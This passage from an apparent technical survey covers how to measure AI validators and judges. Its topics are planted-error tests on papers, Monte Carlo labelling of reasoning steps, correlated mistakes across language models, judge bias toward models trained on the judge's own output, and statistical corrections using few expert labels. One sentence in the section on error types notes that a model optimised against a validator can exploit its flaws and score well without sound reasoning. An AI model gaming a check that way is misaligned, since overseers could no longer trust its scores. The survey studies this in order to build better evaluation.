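Five models then read the altered papers, and each listed up to ten suspicious passages. The table shows how often the list included the planted error.

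| Detector | Gemini's errors | GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% (its own) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% (its own) | 13.6% |

Detectors showed no clear advantage on errors planted by their own model. All five found fewer of the errors GPT-5 planted than of those Gemini planted. The three detectors that had planted nothing found 26% to 38% fewer, GPT-5 found 30% fewer, and Gemini found 42% fewer. Gemini's result might suggest a slight advantage on its own errors, but that advantage would have disappeared if Gemini had found two or three more of GPT-5's.

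The filter makes even this comparison hard to interpret, because it had removed the errors that each model could find in its own work. GPT-5 still found 31% of the errors it had previously missed, more than any other detector, although a model that always missed the same errors should have found very few. Different conditions may partly explain this. In the filter, the model read the paper's source code and only a close match in wording counted as a find, whereas in the test it read a PDF and a language model could also credit a match.

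FLAWS can't measure FNR, because it has no unaltered papers and doesn't check whether the other flagged passages contain mistakes. This also affects the ranking, because GPT-5 typically listed nine passages per paper and Gemini four, which gave GPT-5 more chances to include the planted error. When only the first passage on each list is counted, GPT-5 found 9.0% of all the errors and Gemini 6.6%.

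### Missing information

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used a smaller set of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found nearly all the errors in the first version, so Litvak made them harder to find by deleting text as well as changing it. For example, Litvak removed one paper's explanation of how its main outcome was calculated.

On the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Running the same model again found no more errors, but different systems missed partly different errors, so together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions. In one of them, Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting all measures.

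Deleting a sentence creates an unusual kind of negative, because the paper may still be sound but a reader can't tell. A method that only rewrites sentences, such as HalluPeer's, would never produce one. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, so it is unknown how many are real errors.

Litvak also did not measure false alarms, although the number of comments gives some idea of the work of checking them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it found. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52 planted errors, or about four comments per error. The remaining comments could be false alarms or describe genuine faults in the original papers. Running each system on unaltered copies too would show which comments it makes without the planted errors, but an expert would still have to decide which of those are right.

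Litvak considers the unknown mix of natural errors the most important limitation, and suggests estimating it from the detection rates. If reviewing systems catch 10% of planted errors of a certain type, each error of that type they catch in real papers would represent ten. This assumes that the systems catch natural and planted errors of that type equally often, and that their flags on real papers are correct. As Litvak notes, the method also fails for any type that no system catches, because there are no detections to scale up.

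### Errors that authors admitted

Detection rates for planted errors vary widely with how difficult the developer tried to make the errors to find. GPT-5 found 39% of the errors in FLAWS, each of which a model had already missed once. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested found 60% of the errors they had planted by hand, and Litvak's best system found 71%. The systems and papers also differed, so none of these figures is a general detection rate for research papers.

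Papers withdrawn by their authors are a source of natural errors. Xi and colleagues describe how Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used such papers together with the authors' explanations for withdrawing them. The errors are real and the authors admit them, but they often don't explain exactly where the error is. Son and colleagues (2025) had people locate and annotate errors, which produced 91 errors from 83 papers. Xi and colleagues chose to plant errors instead because annotation takes a lot of expert work and yields few errors.

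Withdrawn papers also contain only errors that somebody noticed, which may be easier to detect than those still in the literature. Planted errors avoid this bias. Many withdrawn papers never went through peer review, so they may contain other mistakes. If a detector finds one of those instead of the error the authors admitted, the test counts it as a false alarm.

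## Labelling models that make the same mistakes as the models they check

Developers know where an error is if they planted it, but when a model makes its own mistake in a long solution, someone has to find the step that went wrong. Paying people to read every step is expensive, so developers of mathematical validators often use another model to do the labelling. That model also makes mistakes, which may be the same ones the validator is meant to catch.

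### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Monte Carlo estimation is a widely used method for labelling the training data of process reward models, which are validators that score each step of a solution as a separate candidate. The method requires problems with known final answers, but not human verdicts on the steps. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Many developers, including Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *SCAN*, turn this score into a yes-or-no label by counting a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

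The score measures whether the completer can reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is right. One problem in Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. Suppose a solution correctly writes 10,101 as 3 × 3,367, and then 3,367 as 7 × 481. The remaining step is to factor 481 as 13 × 37, which gives the answer 3 + 37 = 40. If the completer always treats 481 as prime, every continuation ends in 3 + 481 = 484, and the correct step 3,367 = 7 × 481 gets a score of zero. The step before it probably does too. Correct steps are then labelled wrong because of a mistake the completer makes after them.

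The opposite error occurs when the completer repairs a wrong step. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two perfect squares differ by 133 and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with those numbers and ends up with a fraction. A strong one switches to 19 × 7 when those numbers don't lead to whole numbers, and reaches the right answer, 205, so the wrong step gets the label "correct".

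With more continuations, a completer is less likely to label a correct step wrong but more likely to label a wrong step correct. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time from a correct but difficult step, and 30% of the time from a wrong step that it can repair. With eight continuations, it would label the correct step wrong 43% of the time and the wrong step correct 94% of the time. With 32, these rates would be 3% and almost 100%.

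### How noisy the labels are

Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, if there was one. The noise ratio was 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Completers tended to place the first error too early on problems they rarely solved. When the Qwen model placed errors too late, it was mostly on problems it usually solved.

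Xie and colleagues compared step labels from seven completers with those in PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The labels matched the human ones between 61.0% and 66.5% of the time, depending on the completer. Using a larger completer did not help. Labels from the largest, with 32 billion parameters, matched 63.1% of the time, while those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters matched 66.5% of the time.

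Both groups then tried to clean the labels. Ding and colleagues kept problems that the completer usually solved and softened the labels just before the apparent error, which reduced the noise ratio to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Xie and colleagues had a language model identify continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labelled, and counted those as failures. They then trained the validator in rounds, replacing any label that differed sharply from the validator's own score.

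The table compares validators built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first two result columns are averages over ProcessBench's four problem sets. F1 here combines the share of flawed solutions in which the validator located the first error with the share of valid solutions it accepted.

| Step labels used in training | First error located | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 20% | 29% | 30.4 |
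| Same, without repaired steps | 35% | 28% | 44.3 |
| Same, relabelled in rounds | 47% | 26% | 57.4 |
| SCAN, larger training set | 53% | 34% | 59.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 42% | 10% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo and a stronger critic model (Qwen team) | 63% | 11% | 73.5 |

Cleaning the labels produced better validators. Ding and colleagues also report that SCAN outperforms human labels, and it does on F1. But SCAN's validator rejected a third of valid solutions, while the one trained on human labels rejected a tenth. On olympiad problems, the rates were 52% and 13%. We would expect this if completers often fail to finish hard problems and the validator learns to treat difficult steps as wrong. A developer who caps FNR might well prefer the human labels.

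The Qwen team got the best results by adding a larger model's direct judgments to the Monte Carlo labels. They also trained their validator on about 1.5 million examples, compared with 264,000 in the human-labelled set. When Ding and colleagues combined SCAN with a critic model on 100,000 examples, F1 was only 60.8, so much of the Qwen team's lead may come from the amount of data. A validator trained on a critic model's judgments can also learn to miss the same errors as the critic.

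Some types of error remain harder to catch than others even after the labels are cleaned. In a small sample, SCAN's validator was right on 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. By the blind-spot formula, its TNR in use would depend heavily on the mix of errors. A model optimised against such a validator can also learn to exploit the validator's mistakes and score well without sound reasoning.

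### A weak labeller and a strong one

Wang and colleagues use two completers, one weak and one strong, and keep only the steps on which their labels agree. They checked this on 50 problems from PRM800K. The weak completer, Mistral-7B, labelled 78.2% of steps correctly, and the strong one, Qwen2.5-72B, labelled 83.4% correctly. When the two agreed, their labels were correct 94.1% of the time.

The gain depends on how the completers differ. If two completers are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, the accuracy where they agree should be:

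accuracy where they agree = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

The table compares this prediction with Wang and colleagues' measurements for four pairs.

| Completers | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and weak: Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B | 93.5% | 82.3% |
| Strong and strong: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B | 96.5% | 85.6% |
| Weak and strong: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | 94.7% | 94.1% |
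| Weak and strong: Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Two completers from different families but of similar strength shared many mistakes. The measured figure for the weak pair implies that both were wrong on about 16% of steps, compared with 4% if their mistakes had been independent. The most accurate pair came from the same family but differed greatly in strength.

A weak completer mostly labels correct steps as wrong, while a strong one more often labels wrong steps as correct. These mistakes can't occur on the same step, so keeping only the steps on which both completers agree removes them. The steps that remain mislabelled are correct steps that neither completer can finish from and wrong steps that both can repair. The filter also discards wrong steps that only the strong completer can repair, so the remaining negatives over-represent errors that ruin the whole solution.

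The accuracy figures are weak evidence of good labelling because most steps are correct. In PRM800K as a whole, people rated 76% of steps good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. A labeller that called every step "correct" would therefore be right at least 76% of the time, about as often as the weak completer. Wang and colleagues do not report what share of the steps labelled incorrect were actually incorrect.

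The method may also become less useful as completers improve. When Wang and colleagues used a reasoning model as the strong completer, it labelled more than 98% of steps as correct, because it usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. A developer would get hardly any negatives from such a model.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale. The study took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and calculated how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions), the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from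 questions with one very tempting wrong option, which would also mislead people.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, coming from the same company added 6.6, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

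Shared mistakes directly affect labels. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company or family.

Later work suggests that adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors:

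effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Unanimous agreement was not enough to ensure correctness in *ProofVerifier* either.

Some of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the majority verdict may not be the only defensible one, but ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This estimate is based on labels drawn at random from the pool of 100, so it doesn't account for any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

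Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often an entire panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematical problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is few, and a wrong reference answer would also make every model appear to fail. If the failures are real, no vote among the 67 models could have produced the right answer to those problems.

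### Judges and models trained on their output

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of these "students" on two sets of questions.

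The leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student relative to the other judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both students. A better student should do well with both judges, so quality alone does not produce a high score.

| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
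|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so the bias may depend on particular models more than the paper's general conclusion suggests. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased, because it averages over both and doesn't compare either with human verdicts. Li and colleagues also found that leakage increased with the share of synthetic data in training and with how closely the generator and judge were related.

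The bias mainly affected subjective questions, so it may be weaker when a judge only has to decide whether a proof or claim is correct. Even so, a developer who trains a validator on one model's critiques should not rely on that model to grade the validator's critiques, because a high grade might reflect a familiar style.

### Does a different model family help?

Mixing model families seems to help when one model checks another's answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a validator as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model solves half of its problems and a validator has an FNR of 10% and a TNR of 80%, about 82% of accepted answers would be right, a gain of 32 points. With a TNR of 50%, the gain would be 14 points.

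Average gains were largest when the validator came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Part of the difference in gain may instead come from how much room there is for improvement. A model that solves 90% of problems can gain at most 10 points by checking its own answers, but could gain much more by checking a weaker model's. Lu and colleagues did find smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more similar, which supports their explanation. They count a company's base models and its further-trained models as separate families, so "different family" does not always mean a different company.

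The benefit is much smaller when two models judge the same claims, as a labeller and a validator do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets. For the comparison of families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of false claims that two validators accept (1 − TNR for each), and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then:

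share of false claims that both accept = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two models each have a TNR of 80% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims would be accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%, and independent errors would reduce it to 4%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but raising both TNRs to 85% would reduce it to 6.8%, so a modest improvement in accuracy can help more than switching to a different model family.

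With one type of probe, pairs of models from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise came partly from two families with only one model each, which were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the share was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether their families differed.

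Studies of written answers also found that most of the correlation remains:

| Comparison | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen: mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

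Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 votes, which is fewer votes than the full panel was worth. Different company names don't guarantee different models either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no published connection between the two.

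Developers therefore have good reason to generate and judge candidates with models from different families, but they shouldn't expect this to make a labeller's mistakes independent of the validator's. Wang and colleagues' step labels improved more from a difference in model strength than from a difference in family. The labeller can also be given information that the validator lacks, as Nie and colleagues' voting model was given the reference solution, but none of these studies measures how much that reduces shared mistakes.

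Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their outputs were false, and at least 2% to 11% could be proved false from contradictions alone. Exactly half of the claims were false by design, so these shares would differ elsewhere. The check also misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because those verdicts are as consistent as accepting only the true one.

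## Setting thresholds and correcting error rates with few expert labels

Because models share so many mistakes, adding more models can't replace expert labels. But experts may only have time to label a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, so it matters which ones they read and what the developer calculates from their labels.

### A threshold from valid examples alone

Only valid candidates can be falsely rejected, so a developer needs no negatives to set a threshold that keeps false rejections within a limit. Nie and colleagues tried this with 100 valid solutions to Putnam problems outside their test set. Each solution had a score from 0 to 16, based on the number of votes against it.

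To keep FNR within 5%, it might seem enough to pick the threshold that rejects five of the 100 solutions. But by chance, these 100 could have lower scores than valid solutions generally do, and the true FNR would then exceed 5%. With five rejections, the risk of this is about 60%. Nie and colleagues wanted a risk of at most 10%. They sorted the *n* scores from lowest to highest, set the threshold at the *k*th, and rejected only solutions that scored above it. For a limit τ, the risk is at most the probability that *k* or more of *n* valid solutions score below the level that a share 1 − τ of all valid solutions stay under:

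risk ≤ Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) (1 − τ)ʲ τⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. For 100 solutions and a 5% limit, the smallest suitable *k* is 99, so the threshold can reject only one of the 100. A developer needs at least 45 valid examples for a 5% limit, even if the threshold rejects none of them.

The table shows the results on the test proofs.

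| Limit on FNR | Method | Valid proofs rejected, of 50 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Whole-proof voting | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 | 45 (77.6%) |
| 10% | Whole-proof voting | 1 | 17 (29.3%) |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 | 47 (81.0%) |

Both methods stayed within the limits, but whole-proof voting met the 5% limit by accepting every proof. At the 10% limit, the valid solutions led to the same threshold for both methods, 15 votes out of 16. One method rejected nearly three times as many invalid proofs as the other at that threshold, but measuring this difference required negatives.

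The limit also holds only for valid candidates similar to those used to set it. FREA showed that a reaction filter that accepts 95% of recorded reactions can still reject more than a third of the feasible proposals.

### Correcting for impure labels

When a developer measures TNR on synthetic negatives, some of them may be valid by accident. Let π be the purity, *r* the share of all intended negatives that the validator rejects, and *f* the rate at which it rejects the accidentally valid ones. Then:

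*r* = π × TNR + (1 − π) × *f*

Solving for TNR gives the correction:

TNR = (*r* − (1 − π)*f*) / π

FREA's generated reactions had a purity of 256/289, or about 89%. Suppose a validator rejects 85% of them, and let *f* be the share it rejects among those that aren't actually negatives. Its true-negative rate (TNR) is about 92% if *f* is 30%, and about 87% if *f* is 67%. If *f* is also 85%, the TNR equals the observed 85% and no correction is needed.

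A developer can't assume that *f* equals the FNR on ordinary valid candidates. The BARTSmiles forward model that Yu and colleagues tested rejected 37% of the feasible proposals but 82% of the feasible generated reactions. Its TNR on generated reactions was 88.7%. Trusting every label would have given 87.9%, while correcting that figure with an *f* of 37% would have given about 94%, a much larger error.

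Purity is uncertain too. If experts read 50 intended negatives and find five valid, the estimated purity is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. With *r* at 85% and *f* at 30%, TNR could then be between about 87% and 100%.

The correction also can't account for types of error that the generator never makes. In the earlier proof example, every label was right, so the formula would leave the measured TNR 17 points too high.

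### How little a small sample shows

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each rejected only 4 of the 14 zero-yield reactions in FREA that the chemists had judged infeasible. That is a rejection rate of 29%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 12% to 55%. If 5% of candidates were valid and FNR were 5%, an expert would have to review about 19 accepted candidates to find each valid one at a 12% rejection rate, and about 10 at 55%.

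A perfect score can be misleading. A validator that misses 10% of negatives still has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. By the usual rule of thumb, a validator with no misses among *n* negatives could have a true miss rate as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that a validator misses fewer than 1% therefore takes about 300 confirmed negatives without a miss.

Rejection rates for individual types of error are even harder to estimate. The earlier sample of 30 natural negatives is expected to include six misapplied theorems. Even if the validator missed all six, its true rejection rate for that type could be nearly 40%.

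### Prediction-powered inference

Automatic verdicts are plentiful but may be biased, while expert verdicts are reliable but scarce. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine them. A model judges *N* candidates without expert labels and *n* candidates with them. The developer averages its verdicts on the first group, then subtracts its average error on the second:

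estimate = mean(*F*) over the *N* − mean(*F* − *Y*) over the *n*

Here *F* is the model's verdict and *Y* the expert's, with 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. The 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of (*F* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *F* / *N*)

Suppose a judge model checks 10,000 proofs that a validator accepted and calls 80% of them valid. Experts and the judge both label another 200 accepted proofs, picked at random. The judge calls 162 of these valid (81%) and the experts 142 (71%), because the judge passed 24 invalid proofs and rejected four valid ones. Subtracting this 10-point overestimate from 80% gives an estimated 70% of accepted proofs that are valid, give or take 5.1 percentage points. The 200 expert labels alone would give 71%, give or take 6.3 points, and matching the precision of the combined estimate would take about 310 expert labels.

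A poor judge can make the interval wider than expert labels alone would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to prevent this by multiplying every automatic verdict by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. With a suitable λ, the estimate is at least as precise as with expert labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75, which narrows the margin to 4.8 points.

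To get the validator's error rates, the developer has to repeat this for the candidates the validator rejected. If 30% of 10,000 accepted candidates and 95% of 40,000 rejected ones are invalid, the validator rejected 38,000 of the 41,000 invalid candidates, for a TNR of 93%, and 2,000 of the 9,000 valid ones, for an FNR of 22%.

The method remains valid even if the judge is poor or makes the same mistakes as the validator. If both miss misapplied theorems, a random expert sample will contain such errors in their natural proportion, and the correction will account for them. The basic method does require that the expert-labelled candidates come from the same population as the others and that the judge did not train on them. If all the candidates are synthetic, the estimate will be precise but will apply only to synthetic candidates.

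### Correcting for a judge's sensitivity and specificity

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for disease screening in 1978. It requires the judge's sensitivity, which is 1 − FNR, and its specificity, which is TNR. If the judge accepts a share *a* of all candidates, then the share that are valid is:

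*p* = (*a* + TNR − 1) / (TNR − FNR)

A judge with a TNR of 70% and an FNR of 10% will accept 33% of candidates when 5% are valid, more than six times the true share. The correction formula recovers the true share as (33% + 70% − 100%) / (70% − 10%) = 5%.

But the developer has to estimate both rates from expert labels. With 100 confirmed positives and 100 confirmed negatives, the margin on that 5% would be about 14 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the judge's TNR. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the judge on more candidates cannot remove uncertainty about its error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten expert labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. When valid candidates are rare, that is usually the negatives, which are also scarce.

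Sometimes it is better not to use a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. If half the candidates are valid and the judge is equally accurate on valid and invalid ones, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. If only 5% are valid, it has to be right at least about 96% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

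Unlike prediction-powered inference, this correction allows the expert sample to have a different share of valid candidates from the population, so a developer can label equal numbers of positives and negatives even if negatives are far more common. But the judge's TNR and FNR must still be the same in the sample and the population, and TNR depends on the mix of errors. A correction based on synthetic negatives will therefore be wrong if natural errors are harder for the judge to catch than synthetic ones.

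Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them much more misleading. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. It appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, and 33.0 points less accurate after correction with shared error rates, with a confidence interval well below zero.

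The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. TNR minus FNR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so no single pair of rates could suit both. The formula also divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch. When Fiedler used prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model, Gemma came out ahead, but by 14.9 points. A developer who changes the model that generates candidates should therefore check the judge again, and shouldn't expect any correction to compensate for a judge that can barely tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

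### Which candidates experts should read

Having experts review only the candidates on which models disagree seems efficient, but it can give a misleading estimate of how many candidates are invalid. Suppose a validator accepts 1,000 candidates, of which a second model accepts 900 and rejects 100. If 45 of the 900 and 50 of the 100 are invalid, the true share of invalid candidates is 9.5%. An expert who reviews only the 100 disputed candidates will find that half are invalid. Applying that rate to all 1,000 gives an estimate of 50%, while assuming that the other 900 are all valid gives 5%.

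The remedy is to sample both groups and weight each sampled candidate by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the expert reads 50 from each group, a disputed candidate counts as two and an undisputed one as 18. On average, the expert will find 25 invalid candidates in the disputed group and 2.5 in the other, for a weighted total of 25 × 2 + 2.5 × 18 = 95, which is the correct number.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this weighting with automatic verdicts. If *s* is a candidate's chance of going to an expert, the estimate is the average over all candidates of:

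*F* + (*Y* − *F*)/*s* if an expert labelled the candidate, or just *F* if not

If *s* is the same for every candidate, this is prediction-powered inference. Zrnic and Candès make *s* larger where the model is less certain, and report that this can save more than 80% of the labels that ordinary sampling needs. The saving depends on the model being uncertain about the candidates it gets wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a candidate with a 1% chance of selection, that error counts as 100 errors when an expert reads it, which makes the estimate very unstable. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reduces this risk by mixing uncertainty-based sampling with uniform sampling.

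The best split of expert labels also depends on the purpose. To find as many errors as possible, the expert should read the disputed candidates. To estimate the overall error rate in the example with 100 labels, about 80 should go to the undisputed group, because it is nine times as large as the disputed group and contributes most of the uncertainty.

If undisputed candidates have no chance of selection, no weighting can recover the errors among them. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of the more accurate model's errors that a second model exposes by disagreeing:

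share exposed = 1 − (share of false claims both accept) / (the smaller of the two models' miss rates)

In the earlier example of two models with a TNR of 80% each and a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Disagreement exposes about 51% of each model's false accepts, and an expert who reads only disputed claims never sees the rest. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find likely errors among claims that both models accept. Its AUROC was 82% on familiar datasets but only about 65% on new ones, so it could help experts choose which undisputed claims to read, but it could not replace a random sample.

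Selecting disputed cases can also distort training, as it did for Kong, Wu and colleagues, whose validator became too strict.

### Learning without confirmed negatives

A developer with confirmed positives and many unlabelled candidates, but no confirmed negatives, can use positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to do this with an ordinary classifier. The classifier learns to separate the confirmed positives from the unlabelled candidates, even though some of those candidates are valid.

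The key assumption is that every valid candidate has the same chance *c* of having been confirmed. Then:

P(confirmed | candidate) = *c* × P(valid | candidate)

Dividing the classifier's output by *c* therefore gives the probability that a candidate is valid. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are valid and experts have confirmed a random 200 of them, so *c* is 20%. A candidate with an output of 0.1 then has a 50% chance of being valid. The developer can estimate *c* from the average output on confirmed positives held out of training, provided that the features clearly separate valid candidates from invalid ones. Ranking candidates doesn't require *c*, since dividing every output by the same number doesn't change the order.

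Confirmed positives are rarely a random sample of all valid examples. Recorded reactions differ from feasible proposed reactions, and official solutions differ from correct proofs by language models. The classifier may learn to recognise an example's source rather than its validity, as it can with synthetic negatives.

Unlabelled candidates can also help measure TNR. Where valid candidates are rare, a random batch of natural candidates is a high-purity set of negatives that contains every type of natural error. The purity formula applies, with 1 − *p* as the purity and FNR as *f*. A rough estimate of *p* is enough. If a validator rejects 80% of the batch and its FNR is 5%, TNR is about 84% if 5% of candidates are valid and 88% if 10% are.

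This works less well for a very good validator. If it accepts only 6% of the batch, its TNR is about 96% if 2% of candidates are valid and almost 100% if 6% are. The expert would need about 3.2 reviews to find each valid candidate in the first case but barely more than one in the second, so here the developer needs a good estimate of *p*.

### Ranking metrics with damaged text

A developer choosing between validators only needs to know which is better. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tested whether synthetic errors can show this for metrics that score generated text against a reference text. Language models rewrote reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination. A good metric should give lower scores to more badly damaged texts, so the paper ranked metrics by how closely their scores followed the level of damage. It then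 compared this ranking with one based on human judgments of real outputs.

The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. Each range covers three damaging models, with and without examples in the prompt.

| Task | Correlation with human-based ranking |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
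| Reading comprehension in English | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Translating English into Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translating Czech into Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |

For summarisation, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on the model. The high correlations for translation into Ukrainian are partly an artifact, because one family of metrics discards Cyrillic letters by default and any test would rank those metrics near the bottom.

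The Czech results are encouraging, and changing the prompt's wording barely affected them. But the rankings include several versions of the same seven metrics, some clearly poor, so a high correlation doesn't show that the method can pick the better of two good metrics. The best damaging model also varied by task. Qwen 3 gave the highest correlation for English reading comprehension and the lowest for translation into Icelandic, which a developer could not have known without human judgments. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a new task or language may still need a small set of human labels to check the method.
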